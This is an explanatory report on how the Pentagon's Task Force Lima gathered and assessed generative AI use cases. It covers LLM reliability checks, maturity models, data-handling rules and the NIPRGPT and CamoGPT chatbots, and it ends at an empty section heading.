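# How Task Force Lima Collected and Assessed Generative AI Use Cases for the Pentagon

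## How the Pentagon gathered its generative AI proposals

Task Force Lima was a temporary team in the US Department of Defense that existed from August 2023 to December 2024. It examined where the department could use generative AI, meaning software that produces text, images, audio or computer code in reply to a request. The department, also known as the Pentagon, now calls itself the Department of War. The team asked staff who would use the technology to send in *use cases*, each describing a task for which a unit was using generative AI, planned to use it or wanted to. By March 2024 the team had close to 230 of them.

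Most of the interest was in large language models (LLMs), the kind of system behind ChatGPT. An LLM is a neural network trained on a very large amount of text to predict the next *token*, a word or part of a word. It writes by repeating that prediction, one token at a time. Further training turns it into a chatbot that can answer questions and follow instructions.

The procedure does not check whether a sentence is true. Specialists use the term *hallucination* for LLM output that reads as fact but is false or has no basis in its sources. Dartmouth's definitions of AI terms describe such output as "merely statistically plausible". *Data leakage* is the escape of sensitive information, and it can happen even if the model's answer is perfect. Bill Streilein, a Pentagon technology official, said in a December 2023 webinar covered by MeriTalk that when a user sends a prompt to a large model outside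 the department, whatever was in the prompt has in effect already leaked.

Streilein was chief technology officer of the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO), which ran the task force. The CDAO had absorbed an earlier Pentagon body, the Joint Artificial Intelligence Center. The CDAO's job is to bring models built by others into military use. It does not do research or build its own models.

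### The charter

ChatGPT's release in November 2022 surprised the department. Navy Captain M. Xavier Lugo, who later commanded the task force, agreed that it had in CSIS's *Scaling AI-enabled Capabilities at the DOD* (2024), an event transcript. He recalled that by the early summer of 2023, officials wanted to know whether they should use the technology at all, what safeguards it needed, and how they would buy and maintain it. DefenseScoop's *Task Force Lima spurs movement in the DOD to understand generative AI* reports that Joseph Larson, then a deputy chief at the CDAO, described the motive as a combination of concern about misuse and "unrealized and unproved" benefits.

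Deputy Secretary of Defense Kathleen Hicks announced the charter on 10 August 2023 in a two-page memo, the Department of Defense's *Establishment of Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Officer Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2023). She wrote that the department had to explore what the models' scale and speed could do for its missions while working out how to protect itself. The memo set the task force five objectives:

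- accelerate promising generative AI projects;
- bring scattered development and research efforts into one community of practice;
- evaluate solutions across doctrine, training, personnel, policy and the other headings under which the military plans a change;
- educate staff and build a culture of responsible use;
- coordinate the department's dealings with other agencies, foreign partners, industry, universities and civil society.

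The task force could recommend policy but not make it. It passed its lessons to a working council on responsible AI, and issues could go from there to the deputy secretary's management group.

Breaking Defense's *Pentagon launches ‘Task Force Lima’ to study generative AI for defense* (2023) described a timetable that included an assessment of use cases by the second quarter of fiscal 2024 (January to March 2024) and a plan for governance in the following quarter. Collecting use cases is not among the five objectives, and the public copy of the memo has no such timetable. The timetable was presumably in the charter and governance plan that Hicks attached, neither of which is in the public file. Lugo said the limit was 18 months, and he approved of it because without a deadline the team would "start studying this problem forever".

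In an interview for Defense One's *The Pentagon just launched a generative AI task force* (2023), Craig Martell, who then headed the CDAO and had earlier led machine learning at Lyft, said the aim of the list was to find uses whose dangers the department could contain. He gave the first draft of a document as an example, because its author would check every line before passing it to a superior. He ruled out "anything kinetic", meaning anything involving lethal weapons, and left open whether the department had enough useful cases once it understood the risks.

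The launch notice from CDAO (2023) listed five areas in which the department expected generative AI to improve its work: warfighting, business affairs, health, readiness and policy. These areas were chosen before the proposals came in and were broad enough to cover nearly everything the department does.

Lugo divided the work into three lines of effort: "learn", "accelerate" and "guide". Under "learn", the team collected use cases and tracked what industry could offer. "Accelerate" meant helping use cases that needed only something such as a licence, computing infrastructure or a safe place to experiment. "Guide" covered the rules, risk assessments and evaluation methods that the team would hand over at the end. In DefenseScoop's *Inside Task Force Lima’s exploration of 180-plus generative AI use cases*, from November 2023, Lugo called these phases, each feeding the next, but by March 2024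 he was describing them as running side by side, with "learn" as the early focus. The team had started on "guide" early, drafting interim guidance for the department within 30 days of the launch. Its main points were that existing rules still apply and that a human remains accountable for whatever the model writes. CDAO's *Task Force Lima 101* (2023), a set of slides that the team showed to industry on 30 November 2023, includes a fourth line of effort, "Messaging", with nothing listed under it.

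### The data call and the portal

The collection started with a *data call*, a request for information to the whole department, which Streilein paraphrased as "tell us about your favorite generative AI use case". Authorized staff then created accounts on the task force's online portal and entered their proposals. The CDAO also invited submissions from the rest of the federal government, although its officials always described the results as the department's own. The portal stayed open after the first wave of replies, and in March 2024 Lugo said that entries were still arriving.

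Alongside the portal, the task force held meetings, including a kickoff in September 2023 for government staff only. Between 200 and 300 officials attended in person or online, representing every military service, the Coast Guard, several agencies and the senior offices that report to the Secretary of Defense. Lugo gave this account in DefenseScoop's *Task Force Lima chief gives first look at DOD’s vision* (2023), where he also described weekly, monthly and quarterly meetings. The November slides list a senior council on 13 September and working groups on 11 October and 8 November. Lugo conceded that it was hard to track down every generative AI project in such a large and scattered organization.

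Lugo had a core team of about 15 people and close to 500 contacts across the department (491 on the slides), for whom the task force was a secondary duty. He said the contacts ranged from people "watching from the bleachers" to people eager to take part.

Proposals also came from many levels of the military. Lugo said use cases had come from "everything from E-3s" to Strategic Command. E-3 is the third-lowest enlisted pay grade (a private first class in the Army), and Strategic Command is the headquarters responsible for US nuclear forces. A proposal could therefore be one junior soldier's idea or a major command's carefully considered request. Officials never said how many came from each level, and each proposal counts equally in the published totals.

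After collecting the entries, the team sorted them by the capability that submitters wanted. In Nextgov's *DOD's generative AI task force looks for 'blind spots'* (2024), Lugo estimated that submitters wanted only a chatbot in roughly 60% of the cases.

GovCIO Media's *Pentagon Generative AI Task Force Releasing New Exploration Tool Soon* reported that Lugo told a CDAO symposium in February 2024, "This is not a push down, but a pull approach." In a push approach, headquarters picks a tool and issues it to the force, whereas in a pull approach, staff say where they want help and headquarters then looks for suitable technology. Lugo argued that staff gain confidence in generative AI tools, and learn their limits, only by using them, though he did not want to be "reckless" and use the tools for tasks they were not ready for. He made a similar argument about another CDAO programme at the CSIS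 event, where he said that whoever owns a problem should also own the solution.

### The count

The CDAO did not publish a running tally, so the figures come from slides, briefings and interviews, and officials rounded most of them. The lowest, more than 160, appears in Digital Watch's *Pentagon’s new initiative Task Force Lima explores the military potential*, a short, undated summary that cites no source. It is probably from autumn 2023, since every dated figure is higher. Hicks made the total widely known at a press briefing in early November 2023, covered in C4ISRNET's *Pentagon debuts new data and AI strategy after Biden executive order* (2023). The department repeated Streilein's December figure in its own news story, *Trust, Responsibility at Core of DoD Approach to AI* (2023). DefenseScoop's *Pentagon sunsets generative AI task force, launches rapid capabilities cell* reports the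 last public figure, which Martell's successor, Radha Plumb, gave when the task force closed.

| Date | Figure | Who gave it, and where |
|---|---|---|
| Undated, probably autumn 2023 | More than 160 | Digital Watch, no official named for the figure |
| Early November 2023 | Over 180 | Hicks, in C4ISRNET |
| November 2023 | Around 180 | Lugo, in DefenseScoop |
| 30 November 2023 | 184 | Task force slides, CDAO |
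| 14 December 2023 | Nearly 200 | Streilein, in MeriTalk |
| February 2024 | More than 180; about 180 | Lugo, in Nextgov and GovCIO Media |
| 26 March 2024 | Close to 230 | Lugo, at CSIS |
| December 2024 | "Hundreds" of workflows and tasks | Plumb, in DefenseScoop |

Only the figure of 184 is exact. "Nearly 200", two weeks later, may be the same number rounded up, and Lugo's figure for February looks like an old one he was still using. If so, about 180 cases arrived in the first twelve weeks or so after the launch, roughly 15 a week. From the end of November to late March, the total grew by some 46, fewer than three a week. This slowdown is about what one would expect from a one-off request to the whole department followed by a portal that people had to find themselves.

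Plumb's "hundreds" referred to "AI workflows and tasks" that the task force had analysed over 12 months. One use case may contain several of these, so her figure does not continue the earlier counts of use cases. CDAO's *Task Force Lima Executive Summary* (2024), the public summary of the final report, contains no count. The total at closing is therefore unknown, and the last count of use cases is from March.

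The kinds of cases counted matter more than the exact total. Lugo described the exercise as an inventory of the "demand signal" for generative AI, covering projects already under way, projects people thought should go ahead, and projects they only wanted to learn more about. A tool that a maintenance unit used every week and a question that somebody wanted answered would each have added one to the total. No official gave a breakdown, but Hicks said that some of the cases were real, that a few components had adapted models of their own, and that it would be "premature to call most of them operational". It is also unclear whether the team merged duplicates before counting, which could have changed the total considerably if many offices asked separately for much the same chatbot.

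Hicks described the 180 use cases as instances where the tools "could add value for us with oversight". The collection could not yet support that claim. Six weeks later, Streilein said his office was still assessing the cases and trying to understand which of them suited the current technology.

C4ISRNET compared Hicks's number with the more than 685 AI projects that the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, had counted in the department as of early 2021. The comparison gives only a sense of scale, because the auditors counted projects under way in every kind of AI, while the task force's list covered only generative AI and included ideas that nobody had started work on.

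### The request to industry

While staff filled in the portal, the task force also questioned companies and universities through a request for information, open from 6 September to 9 October 2023. MeriTalk reported that the CDAO asked whether respondents had a framework for classifying the threats and weaknesses of LLMs, new methods for assuring that models were accurate, private and robust, and ways of cutting computing cost and time. The CDAO offered neither a contract nor payment. Lugo gave hallucination as an example of a gap he wanted industry to close, including how to measure it, how to guard against it, and whether the remedy lay in the model, the system around it or the way people used it.

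Public sources differ on how many replies the task force received. Lugo told DefenseScoop in November that the team had received more than 120 responses, but the task force's slides of 30 November give a total of 103 white papers. Late replies cannot explain the difference, because the lower figure is the later one. Some replies may not have qualified as white papers. The same slide also says that 122 companies were in contact with the task force, so someone may have confused the number of companies with the number of responses. No public source confirms either explanation.

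The team also met companies in person. Nearly 250 people came to a "Challenge Day" on 27 September, and a procurement forum followed on 30 November. Lugo said at CSIS that companies, knowing the task force was collecting use cases, would present a new capability and ask whether there was a case it could serve. Some of the matching therefore began with a product rather than a use case, so the approach was not purely pull.

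### What a voluntary list can measure

Submissions were voluntary, so the list reflects who heard about the data call, had time to answer it, and already had an idea of what an LLM could do. Lugo acknowledged the last of these when he told the CSIS audience that the use cases were "limited to the imagination and knowledge of the people that submitted" them. The list would omit a unit that had a tedious, text-heavy job but no enthusiast on its staff, and it might include several entries from a unit with one keen officer.

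Limited access to the tools probably skewed the list further. The Pentagon had urged its components not to put government information into public chatbots, and in autumn 2023 the Space Force temporarily stopped its personnel from using web-based generative AI at work. Many submitters had no approved way to try a model on their own documents, so they must have been guessing how it would handle them. The executive summary of December 2024 partly supports this. In it, the CDAO reported that units running pilots were discovering technical and policy problems as well as new opportunities. A form filled in before the pilots could hardly have captured those opportunities.

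The count of 230 use cases is decent evidence of demand. It partly addresses Martell's doubt about whether the department had enough cases, because many people thought they had one. But it does not show whether any of them would save time or improve a decision. The team had to test the cases to learn that, and Lugo presented the list as the start of that work.

To address the problem of imagination, he said the task force would look for potential uses that nobody had submitted and "probably publish that to the force". Shortly afterwards, in DefenseScoop's *Task Force Lima preps new space for generative AI experimentation*, he said the team was already suggesting applications to particular offices, based on conferences, meetings with industry and other research, and had become "a little bit more of a consultant". He thought this help was most needed with uses that involve conversing with machines,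 where he said people still "lack imagination". For example, a fighter pilot could tell a display what to show instead of working through its menus.

The remedy is sensible, but it changes what the list measures. A use that headquarters proposes and an office then adopts reflects headquarters' push more than the office's own demand, but it would still count as demand if the office entered it in the portal. It is impossible to tell from the totals whether this happened often, and the public record of the task force's work contains no catalogue of unsubmitted uses.

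## Chatbots and document summaries for office work

Many of the use cases that Task Force Lima collected were for routine office work. Lugo estimated that submitters wanted only a chatbot in 60% of the cases he was counting in February 2024, or roughly 110. They may have wanted it for different tasks, such as drafting letters, looking up regulations or summarising reports, but Lugo did not break the 60% down further.

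In March 2024 Streilein told a conference that the most promising cases were in the back office, where staff have many forms to fill in and documents to summarise. According to Breaking Defense's *‘Useful’ or ‘dangerous’* (2024), he also picked out intelligence analysts, who already double-check unreliable information in their work.

### Three kinds of use

Lugo told DefenseScoop in spring 2024 that he saw three ways of using the technology:

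- generating and summarising text and documents;
- questioning and analysing data;
- writing code and conversing with machines.

He conceded that the first sounds boring, but thought it very useful. An LLM could quickly summarise thousands of documents, a task that would take a junior officer a long time. The difficulty was "the quality of the output", which a person would still have to check.

One project of this kind was already under way by November 2023. It let staff ask questions about the military's many policies and procedures, such as how to carry out a personnel procedure. Developers often build such an assistant with *retrieval-augmented generation*, in which software first finds the relevant passages and then gives them to the LLM along with the question. The assistant can then cite the passage it used, so a user who doubts an answer can check it against that passage.

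Email summaries, which would spare people from reading every message, are harder to check. Lugo told the symposium that Nextgov covered that he worried a summary might leave out the one email telling the reader to be at a meeting with their boss. This would be an omission rather than a hallucination, since every sentence in the summary could be true. The reader could find it only by going back through the inbox, which the tool was supposed to make unnecessary.

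Lugo's example of asking questions of data came from aircraft maintenance. He said the Air Force had already connected its aircraft data to a tool that lets a maintainer ask how a particular pump performed last week and specify which graphs to include. If the LLM only turns the request into a database query, the readings come from the Air Force's records and the model cannot invent them. It could still query the wrong pump or week, so a careful maintainer would want to see the query as well as the graph.

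The third kind interested Lugo most, but the task force had only just begun to look at it. He confirmed that some department staff were using code generation under human supervision, but would not say where. In The Washington Times (2024), he called "plain language talking to machines" the most basic use case because it could apply to any machine.

Some cases carried almost no risk. Lugo often mentioned sermon writing for chaplains, and at the CSIS event he said chaplains could use an openly available tool for it. Limits on what staff may type into public tools constrained most other cases.

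### Deciding which cases were ready

The task force's first rule was to start with what Lugo called "low-risk mission areas". He set out this rule in September 2023 and told DefenseScoop in November that it still applied, although some units were already making the tools part of their daily work by then.

The slides the CDAO showed to industry that month include a chart with two dimensions, complexity and risk. In notes beside it, the CDAO warns that generative AI "is not the solution to solve every problem" and promises to help units refine their priority cases and develop measures of effectiveness. The title calls the chart "'A' Way" to think about the technology, presumably because the team did not regard it as final.

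Such a chart works best when the risk of a task is stable. It is less useful for email summaries, because their risk depends on what is in the inbox, which nobody knows in advance. A tool that is harmless for summarizing routine notices becomes much riskier when one message changes an order.

For a more detailed assessment, the CDAO's leaders asked the task force to produce acceptability criteria and a maturity model for each use case or group of cases. The criteria set the level of performance a task requires, and the maturity model is a scale of how well an LLM performs that kind of task. In Lugo's example, if a summarisation task needs a particular score, the department has to find a model that reaches it.

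Lugo compared this with self-driving cars. The car industry rates automation from level 0, where a human does all the driving, to level 5, where the car drives itself in all conditions. A car may be able to drive itself on a clear motorway but not on a snowy city street, so its rating means little without the road conditions. In his comparison, the road conditions correspond to the acceptability criteria, and the car's ability to handle them corresponds to its maturity. An LLM could therefore be mature enough to draft a notice but not to summarise a commander's email.

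Streilein used the same comparison to argue that users must always verify an LLM's answers because it "is not an oracle", just as a driver whose car stays in its lane still has to decide when to leave the motorway. Martell told a House subcommittee in March 2024 that some people were claiming level five for LLMs when "objectively speaking, we're really at level three", with a few doing some level-four work. His rating was an impression, because the CDAO had not yet defined its levels for LLMs.

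The comparison is weak for omissions, because a driver can see the car drifting out of its lane and take the wheel, but a person reading a summary sees nothing unusual when it leaves out an email. Martell came close to this objection when he told the subcommittee that checking LLM output takes "a very high cognitive load" and that he was "very uncomfortable" with uses where checking is difficult.

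### How strict would a criterion have to be?

The email case shows why the number is hard to choose. Suppose, using invented figures, that five important emails arrive each working day, that the summary includes each one with probability 0.98, and that misses are independent. The chance that the summary omits at least one important email on a given day is 1 − 0.98⁵, or about 10%. Over twenty working days, which bring 100 important emails, that chance rises to 1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰, or about 87%.

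If the probability rises to 0.999, the 20-day figure falls to about 10%. Lowering it to 1% would require a probability of roughly 0.9999. Under a 98% requirement, which might look strict, most users would still lose an important email within a month.

In practice, misses are probably not independent. For instance, a model might repeatedly miss requests at the end of long messages. At the same average rate, clustered misses make a given reader less likely to lose anything in a month, but readers who do lose something tend to lose more.

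### The search for a maturity model

The CDAO asked industry for help with the scale in autumn 2023. OrangeSlices AI's *DOD CDAO Open Call for Large Language Model Maturity Model Ideas* reproduces the request. The CDAO wanted a model that related classes of use, such as summarisation, analysis and conversation, to measures such as accuracy, completeness and traceability (whether a user can follow an answer back to its source). The model also had to specify acceptability criteria for different uses at different levels of capability. Streilein's slides for the November procurement forum, *Accelerating AI Adoption for DoD Decision Advantage*, added that the model should show where LLMs needed to improve before the department could use them.

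The deadline was 7 December 2023, and more than 35 proposals came in. Nine companies, including Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and Scale AI, were on the agenda of a working session at the CDAO's symposium in February 2024. One proposal came from the defence contractor Parsons. *LLM Maturity Model for AI Risk Management in the DOD* (Gray, 2024) proposed rating each characteristic of a model, such as truthfulness, as basic, developing or mature. At the developing level, a model performs near or slightly below the human average and is unsuitable for unsupervised work. A mature model performs near or above the best humans and can work unsupervised. The scheme is easy to understand, but it requires a trustworthy way to measure each characteristic.

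*Maturity Model Opening Remarks* (Streilein, 2024), the slides that opened the session, described the CDAO's own approach in three steps. The CDAO would list the capabilities a use case needs, decide how much its success depends on each of them, and then assess how mature an LLM was for that use.

The slides also report early trouble measuring the accuracy of LLM answers. The CDAO had tried SelfCheckGPT, which puts the same question to an LLM several times and checks whether the answers agree, on the theory that invented facts will vary between answers. Subject-matter experts' accuracy ratings had almost no relationship with one version of the score and none with another. An office could not safely use such a score to certify a tool, and the alternative, having experts check the answers by hand, is slow.

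### The cost of checking

Blair Johnson of the Georgia Tech Research Institute contributed a simple model of productivity to the same slides. In it, a person asks an LLM for an answer, checks it, and tries again until an answer is acceptable. Let *h* be the time the task takes by hand, *m* the time the LLM takes, *v* the time to check the answer, and *p* the probability that the person accepts it. If the attempts are independent, the person needs 1/*p* of them on average, so the expected time is (*m* + *v*)/*p*. The tool saves time only if *p* is greater than (*m* + *v*)/*h*.

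Johnson gave times for three tasks, and the last column follows from the formula.

| Task | By hand | LLM | Checking | Acceptance rate needed to break even |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Writing a short script | 5 minutes | 3 seconds | 30 seconds | 11% |
| Summarising 10 pages | 45 minutes | 20 seconds | 30 minutes | 67% |
| Listing the names and other entities in a case note | 34 seconds | 3 seconds | 34 seconds | Impossible (109%) |

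Even if every summary were acceptable, the user would work only about one and a half times as fast, because reading the source to check the summary takes most of the time. This limit matters for the task force's list because many of the office cases involved summaries. The sample was small, and Johnson noted that it came from fairly skilled people.

Johnson expected the gains to be larger for less skilled people, because they take much longer to do a task unaided than to check the output. Martell, by contrast, thought LLMs would be most effective in helping experts do better work, and that using them to let novices replace experts was "dangerous". Representative Matt Gaetz objected that many novices were already showing expert ability with these tools. Both sides have a point, but Johnson's model holds only if the user can recognise a bad answer, which novices are least likely to do. Lugo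 wondered whether the military would still have experts to check the output in a generation or two, if staff no longer did the work that makes people experts.

### Was the maturity model ever published?

In March 2024 Streilein promised version 1.0 of the LLM maturity model by the end of June. It would include five levels describing how far an LLM ensured accuracy and completeness on its own, datasets for testing LLMs, and a process for fitting an LLM into a workflow according to its level. It would tell users how much human checking an LLM needed. GovConWire's *CDAO's William Streilein Talks Upcoming LLM Maturity Model* reported that he said it would not be "a bar" that ruled out weaker LLMs. Inside Defense reported that Lugo also expected to release an initial version for comment within a month.

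There is no sign that the CDAO published the maturity model. On 19 June 2024, shortly before the deadline, the office issued a new request for information about gaps in testing and evaluating generative AI, as Lisbeth Perez reported for MeriTalk. The CDAO's executive summary of December 2024 does not mention a maturity model, and it lists "limited test and evaluation techniques" among the problems still holding back deployment. The office may have circulated a version inside the department, but without a public one, outsiders cannot tell what score, if any, a policy assistant or an email tool had to reach.

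### Reliability in late 2026

When Hicks announced the 180 use cases in November 2023, she said that most commercial systems built on LLMs "aren't yet technically mature enough" to comply with the department's ethical principles for AI. She thought that models adapted by the department's components with their own data might make fewer factual errors, partly because developers could design them to cite their sources. She was judging the systems of 2023, and models have improved greatly since then.

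Omissions now look like a bigger problem than hallucinations in AI-written summaries, at least in medicine, where researchers have studied the question closely. *OmitEHR* (Lin, Welch and colleagues, 2026) cites a study in which clinicians found 46 omissions and only 5 hallucinations across 147 summaries of patient charts. In an earlier evaluation of GPT-4, an OpenAI model from 2023, the two faults were almost equally common, with omissions in 47% of emergency department summaries and hallucinations in 42%.

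Lin and colleagues also built a tool to find omissions. They trained it on 5,000 hospital admissions to predict which sentences in a patient's notes a clinician would include in a summary. The tool picks the 100 highest-ranked sentences, and an LLM checks whether the AI-written summary covers each one. Two clinicians reviewed up to ten suspected omissions for each of 25 summaries, and at least one of them confirmed an average of 5.6 per summary. The figure would be lower if both had to agree. The summaries came from Gemini 2.5 Pro, a Google model from 2025, so newer models may do better.

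A second LLM is not a reliable check for omissions. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) cites three audits of AI-written clinical notes in which omissions made up 54% to 86% of errors, and finds that LLM judges are close to chance at spotting them. The paper attributes this to the question "is anything missing?", which gives the judge no text to examine. One remedy that worked was to list the facts in the source and check them one at a time.

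Karkehabadi, Hassanpour and Banchs (2026), in *COVERAGE-TRACE*, start with the source document. They change a single fact in it, such as a date, leave the summary as it was, and measure how much the probability a language model assigns to the summary shifts. A large shift in probability suggests that the summary covers the fact, and a small one suggests that the summary omits it. Either method might suit an email tool, although someone would still have to decide which facts were important.

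The best models are now very accurate on simple questions, but somewhat less consistent. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that people find easy, arranged in groups of four related prompts. The top five models scored 96% to 98% on a single try, but averaged 86% when they had to succeed consistently across repeated tries and closely related prompts.

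The drop is close to what the calculation in the email example predicts, since four independent tries at 97% would all succeed about 89% of the time. It can't be used directly as an error rate for office work. Kelly and colleagues chose questions on which a failure would be surprising, and 73% of the wrong answers involved visual perception, so the same models are probably more consistent with emails and policy documents than the 86% suggests.

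## War planning, logistics and sensitive data

### Updating an operation plan

Task Force Lima used an example from war planning when it presented its work to industry in November 2023. The CDAO slides follow Lieutenant Colonel Bob Stackhouse, presumably an invented officer, at a *combatant command*, a headquarters that directs operations in a region or a function and draws on all the services. He leads a group of planners who must update an operation plan, the detailed plan for a possible campaign. The plan and its annexes are so long that just reviewing them takes a great deal of time.

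The planners start by scanning paper documents and extracting the text so that an LLM can use it. They also import current data from outside sources to help them analyze the enemy and the terrain. Some of the material is open-source and some is classified, and the planners need it to choose targets and to keep friendly units from interfering with one another's fire.

The logistics officer then asks the LLM how much fuel the preferred course of action would use, and refines the answer over several prompts. The LLM cites its source documents. The officer uses the answers to plan temporary sites near the fighting where aircraft can refuel and rearm. Other planners use the LLM's summaries in first drafts of three documents covering the strategic situation, the broad approach to the campaign, and the commander's options.

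The task force proposed measuring the model's speed and doctrinal accuracy, and the planning group's efficiency and effectiveness. Measuring the group as well is sensible, because planners could lose the time a fast model saves if they have to correct its drafts. But the slides contain no target values, so the example lacks the acceptability criteria that the CDAO wanted for each use case.

The task force warned that the model's output might contradict military doctrine or rest on misread data, and that planners might wrongly assume the model was an authority on a subject. The remedies were review by human experts and *reinforcement learning from human feedback*, in which people rate a model's answers and further training makes highly rated kinds of answer more likely.

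The fuel question shows how misread data could get past a reviewer. If a manual gave a helicopter's fuel use as 1,000 pounds an hour (an invented figure) and the model read this as gallons, the estimate would be almost seven times too high, because jet fuel weighs a little under seven pounds a gallon. The citation would lead to the right page, and the officer would catch the mistake only by checking the unit as well as the number. Citations help even less with the total for the whole force. That figure depends on the number of aircraft, the hours flown and the rate of use, and it may not appear in any source, so someone has to redo the calculation to check it.

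Training on feedback could teach a model to follow doctrine more reliably, but it would not check a particular fuel estimate. Both remedies also depend on experts who doubt the model, so excessive trust is the hardest of the three risks for them to address. An expert who trusts the model too much will review its drafts less carefully and give high ratings to its mistakes.

Martell had ruled out "anything kinetic" when the task force began. The example of updating a plan includes data for targeting, so although it doesn't involve firing a weapon, it is much closer to that limit than the draft documents he had in mind.

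### The logistics test at GIDE 9

The CDAO could try out this kind of work at the Global Information Dominance Experiments (GIDE), where military staff test new software about every 90 days, compared with every 12 to 18 months for ordinary exercises. Colonel Matthew Strohmeyer, a former fighter pilot and war planner, ran the series. At the CSIS event in March 2024, a week after GIDE 9 ended, he described one of its tests.

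Staff from several combatant commands had to work out how to move supplies between locations, including which vehicle or other means to use. They had very little time to produce the kind of recommendation a command's head of logistics would make. Only one of the two groups had a generative AI tool. The tool cited its sources so that users could check its answers for hallucinations.

Strohmeyer called this a "single blind test" but did not say who was blinded. In medical trials, the term usually means that patients do not know which treatment they are getting. The staff at GIDE 9 must have known whether they had the tool, so perhaps the people judging the recommendations did not know which group had written them. There are no public figures for the number of participants, their error rates or the time they saved. Without these, the test is evidence that real logistics staff could use such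 a tool under time pressure, but not that the tool improved their recommendations.

When the moderator asked about results, Strohmeyer described what had worked across the GIDE series but did not compare the two groups. He saw value in two uses. One was retrieving open-source information, which there is too much of for people to read. For example, staff could ask for recent changes to the road network in an area and then check the sources. The other was drafting the reports that keep a commander informed, for a person to edit.

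MeriTalk reported that he said LLMs could save "hundreds and hundreds of hours". In the transcript, he used that phrase for the time combatant commands spend producing such information for commanders. He did not say how much of that time the tools had saved.

Showing sources is a good defence against invented facts, but a source can be wrong, and an enemy has reason to plant false reports of a blocked road. The sources also do not show what the tool missed, such as a road change.

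### Where the data could go

Even an accurate public chatbot could not have handled Stackhouse's plan, because prompts can leak information, as Streilein described in December 2023. The company running an outside model may store prompts, and if it later trains on them, other users may be able to extract some of their content. Lugo said in DefenseScoop's *New interim DOD guidance ‘delves into the risks’ of generative AI* that the world was still learning how far people could interrogate models for information from earlier prompts.

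Streilein said in a webinar covered by MeriTalk that many of the use cases involved sensitive data. The CDAO could use harmless material to experiment with outside models, but it was also looking into what it would take to host its own model at several classification levels. He thought a smaller model might be enough for some cases.

The interim guidance of 2023 set the rules in the meantime. The department kept the document internal, but a CDAO spokesperson gave DefenseScoop its four main points:

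- **Risk:** components should not simply ban the tools. They should document the risks of each use, justify those they accept and plan to reduce the rest.
- **Input:** staff may not enter classified information or *controlled unclassified information* into public tools. The latter is sensitive material that is not secret but needs protection, such as personal or health data. Anything they do enter must already have approval for public release.
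- **Accountability:** staff answer for decisions they make with the tools' help, and should cross-check the output.
- **Citation:** the department encourages staff to label documents that they wrote with the tools.

The requirement for public-release approval is broader than the ban on sensitive material. Most routine office email is neither classified nor especially sensitive, but nobody has approved it for release. The rule therefore also barred submitters from using public chatbots for much of the office work they wanted help with.

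Lugo explained the choice of tools with an analogy. The "wild" was everything outside the Pentagon, the "zoo" was the department, and the "cages" were closed areas inside it where staff could use a model safely. A chaplain could draft a sermon with a tool outside the Pentagon, but an operation plan that drew on classified data required a closed area on a classified network.

| Information | Where staff could use a model | Example |
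|---|---|---|
| Approved for public release | Public tool | A sermon with no private details |
| Other unclassified information, including controlled information | Approved tool on a protected government system | A personnel record |
| Classified information | Model on a classified network | The operation plan |

The sermon belongs in the first row only because of what the chaplain types. A chaplain who added a soldier's medical history to make the sermon more personal would break the rule.

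At GIDE, Strohmeyer's team used separate tools for unclassified and classified work. Lugo acknowledged that keeping a model in a closed environment had a drawback, because users wanted the newest models and those were outside it. He had asked companies to find a way to bring those models in and keep them up to date.

Harmless facts can become sensitive when combined, so sorting documents by sensitivity does not fully solve the problem. For instance, fuel orders at five bases might each be unclassified but together reveal where an operation will begin. Officials call this *classification by aggregation*. An LLM that summarises many documents at once makes it more likely, even on a secure network. In December 2024, the CDAO recommended further research on classification by aggregation.

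### The Space Force halt

The interim guidance allowed the services to set stricter rules, and the Space Force did. On 29 September 2023 its chief technology and innovation officer, Lisa Costa, told personnel to stop using web-based generative AI for work unless her office approved it. KSL's *US Space Force pauses use of AI tools like ChatGPT* reports that the reason was "data aggregation risks". Stars and Stripes (2023) reported that Costa expected generative AI to "revolutionize our workforce" but had concerns about cybersecurity, data handling and procurement, and that she planned new guidance within 30 days.

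A halt like this stops approved use immediately, but people still have the same reasons to want a chatbot, and some may turn to a personal phone. By February 2025 the Space Force had changed direction. *USSF Paused AI Adoption in ’23; Now It’s Looking to Automate Ops*, in Air & Space Forces Magazine, quoted Seth Whitworth, an official in the Space Force's cyber and data office, as saying the service had "done so much" to explore and expand its use of AI.

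### NIPRGPT and CamoGPT

The next steps that the CDAO listed in the executive summary included faster expansion of two experimental chatbots, NIPRGPT and CamoGPT, so that employees would not spill information by querying commercial services.

The Air Force Research Laboratory (AFRL) released NIPRGPT in June 2024 on the department's unclassified network. In the launch notice, AFRL's chief information officer, Alexis Bonnell, called it a "critical bridge" while larger commercial tools went through security checks. It attracted 80,000 users in three months and 700,000 in all, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Pentagon Brings ChatGPT into Its Official AI Tool Set*. Even a secure tool needed each service's trust, however, and the Army blocked NIPRGPT from its networks in April 2025.

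The Army's AI Integration Center began building its own tool, CamoGPT, in 2024, using Army doctrine and training materials. Tradewinds, a CDAO site for finding and buying AI tools, lists CamoGPT as an experiment that staff may use with controlled unclassified information, with a separate version on a classified network, so it could run in two of Lugo's cages.

Neither chatbot became the department's main tool. On 9 December 2025 the Pentagon launched GenAI.mil, which offers commercial models to its whole workforce, and the Air Force decided to close NIPRGPT on 31 December, earlier than planned. DefenseScoop reported in *Air Force sunsetting NIPRGPT generative AI platform by Dec. 31* that users had three weeks to move and no export tool, and that their uploaded files would not transfer automatically.

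The Army kept CamoGPT in a smaller role. It told DefenseScoop for *Army's CamoGPT won't be phased out* (2026) that the tool had returned to research and development, including tests of AI agents, after the Army opened a separate workspace with more than 23 commercial models. In August 2026, the company EdgeRunner AI and the Army centre announced a model trained partly on CamoGPT data. Intelligence Community News' *EdgeRunner and U.S. Army AI2C collaborate* says the model can run on local machines without an outside connection.

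Companies have now met much of Lugo's challenge. *The military's ChatGPT is now live via the Pentagon's GenAI platform* (Oliverio, 2026) reported that the department added ChatGPT Mil to GenAI.mil, alongside Google's Gemini, on 31 August 2026. The department approved ChatGPT Mil for controlled unclassified information at Impact Level 5, one of its cloud-security standards. Staff can now use it for material that the 2023 guidance kept out of the public version of ChatGPT. The approval does not cover classified information, so Stackhouse would still need a different system.

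### The case against general-purpose models

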